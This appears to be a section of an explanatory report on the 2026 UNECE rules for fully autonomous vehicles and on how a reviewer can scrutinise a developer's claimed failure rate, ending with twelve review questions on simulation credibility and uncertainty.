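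On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulation adopted the first global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers must present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle does not pose an unreasonable risk. Virtual testing tools must meet strict credibility criteria (UN News, 2026). According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, the drafts rely more on the safety case, safety management and monitoring in service than on fixed pass-or-fail tests.

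The binding version is not yet in force and cannot take effect before 2027. A United Nations notice (2026) shows that the Secretary-General received the draft regulation on 28 July 2026, which started a procedure that allows six months for objections. There is also a companion document for countries under a different agreement, including the United States, and each country can decide how much of it to adopt, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs (2026) also lists draft guidance on interpreting the rules, which covers the credibility of simulations.

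The reviewer of a safety case must judge how much confidence the evidence deserves, and that confidence is hard to quantify. Pasman and Rogers, in *Can we verify and intrinsically validate risk assessment results?*, describe a test of twelve techniques for quantifying it. For every technique, the testers found a case in which it gave an implausible answer. An explicit failure-rate distribution at least lets the reviewer check the data and assumptions separately.

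Risk estimates often come without a statement of their uncertainty. Pasman and Rogers say that in the chemical process industry, independent analysts can reach results that differ by orders of magnitude, and that giving ranges for these results is essential but uncommon. Bishop and colleagues likewise say that public communication about risk seldom addresses the possibility that a safety claim is wrong.

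A reader of a developer's published failure rate should first find out whether it comes from simulation or from counting failures on real roads. A counted rate does not depend on a disturbance model. Its uncertainty comes mainly from the number of failures and from whether future driving will resemble the driving that produced the count. A simulated rate needs the further checks below.

### Questions for a reviewer

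1. What counts as one episode, and does the rate refer to one car or to a fleet? This detects comparisons with a limit in different units or for a different population.
2. Would the headline number change if the log were ten times shorter with the same average? If not, it is probably a plug-in estimate that ignores parameter uncertainty.
3. Does the interval keep shrinking towards zero width as the analyst simulates more episodes? If so, it covers only simulation error and will contain the true rate much less often than it claims.
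4. How many independent observations does the log contain? Counting correlated time steps as independent can make the interval far too narrow.
5. How far beyond the largest logged disturbance do the failures lie, and what rate does another plausible distribution give? This detects an estimate that depends mainly on the assumed shape of the tail.
6. Did the developer use the same log to tune the agent or to choose which version to submit? A mild log then leads to a weaker agent as well as a low estimate.
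7. When does the simulation draw a new θ? Drawing one at every time step removes most of the parameter uncertainty.
8. Does any variable in the outer loop of a nested simulation change from one episode to the next? If so, the spread is partly a measure of sensitivity, as Jyrkama and Pandey object, and overstates the uncertainty about the rate.
9. How many effective failures support the upper percentile? A small number suggests that a few heavily weighted episodes determine the result, or that the simulation has missed some failures.
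10. Does the averaged rate rise when the analyst narrows the posterior around its centre? If so, the low rate may come from lack of knowledge instead of evidence of safety.
11. Did the analyst multiply the average failure rates of safeguards that depend on the same uncertain parameters? This understates the chance that they fail together.
12. Does the fleet calculation use the same θ for every episode? If not, it overstates the chance of at least one failure and can greatly understate the chance of many.
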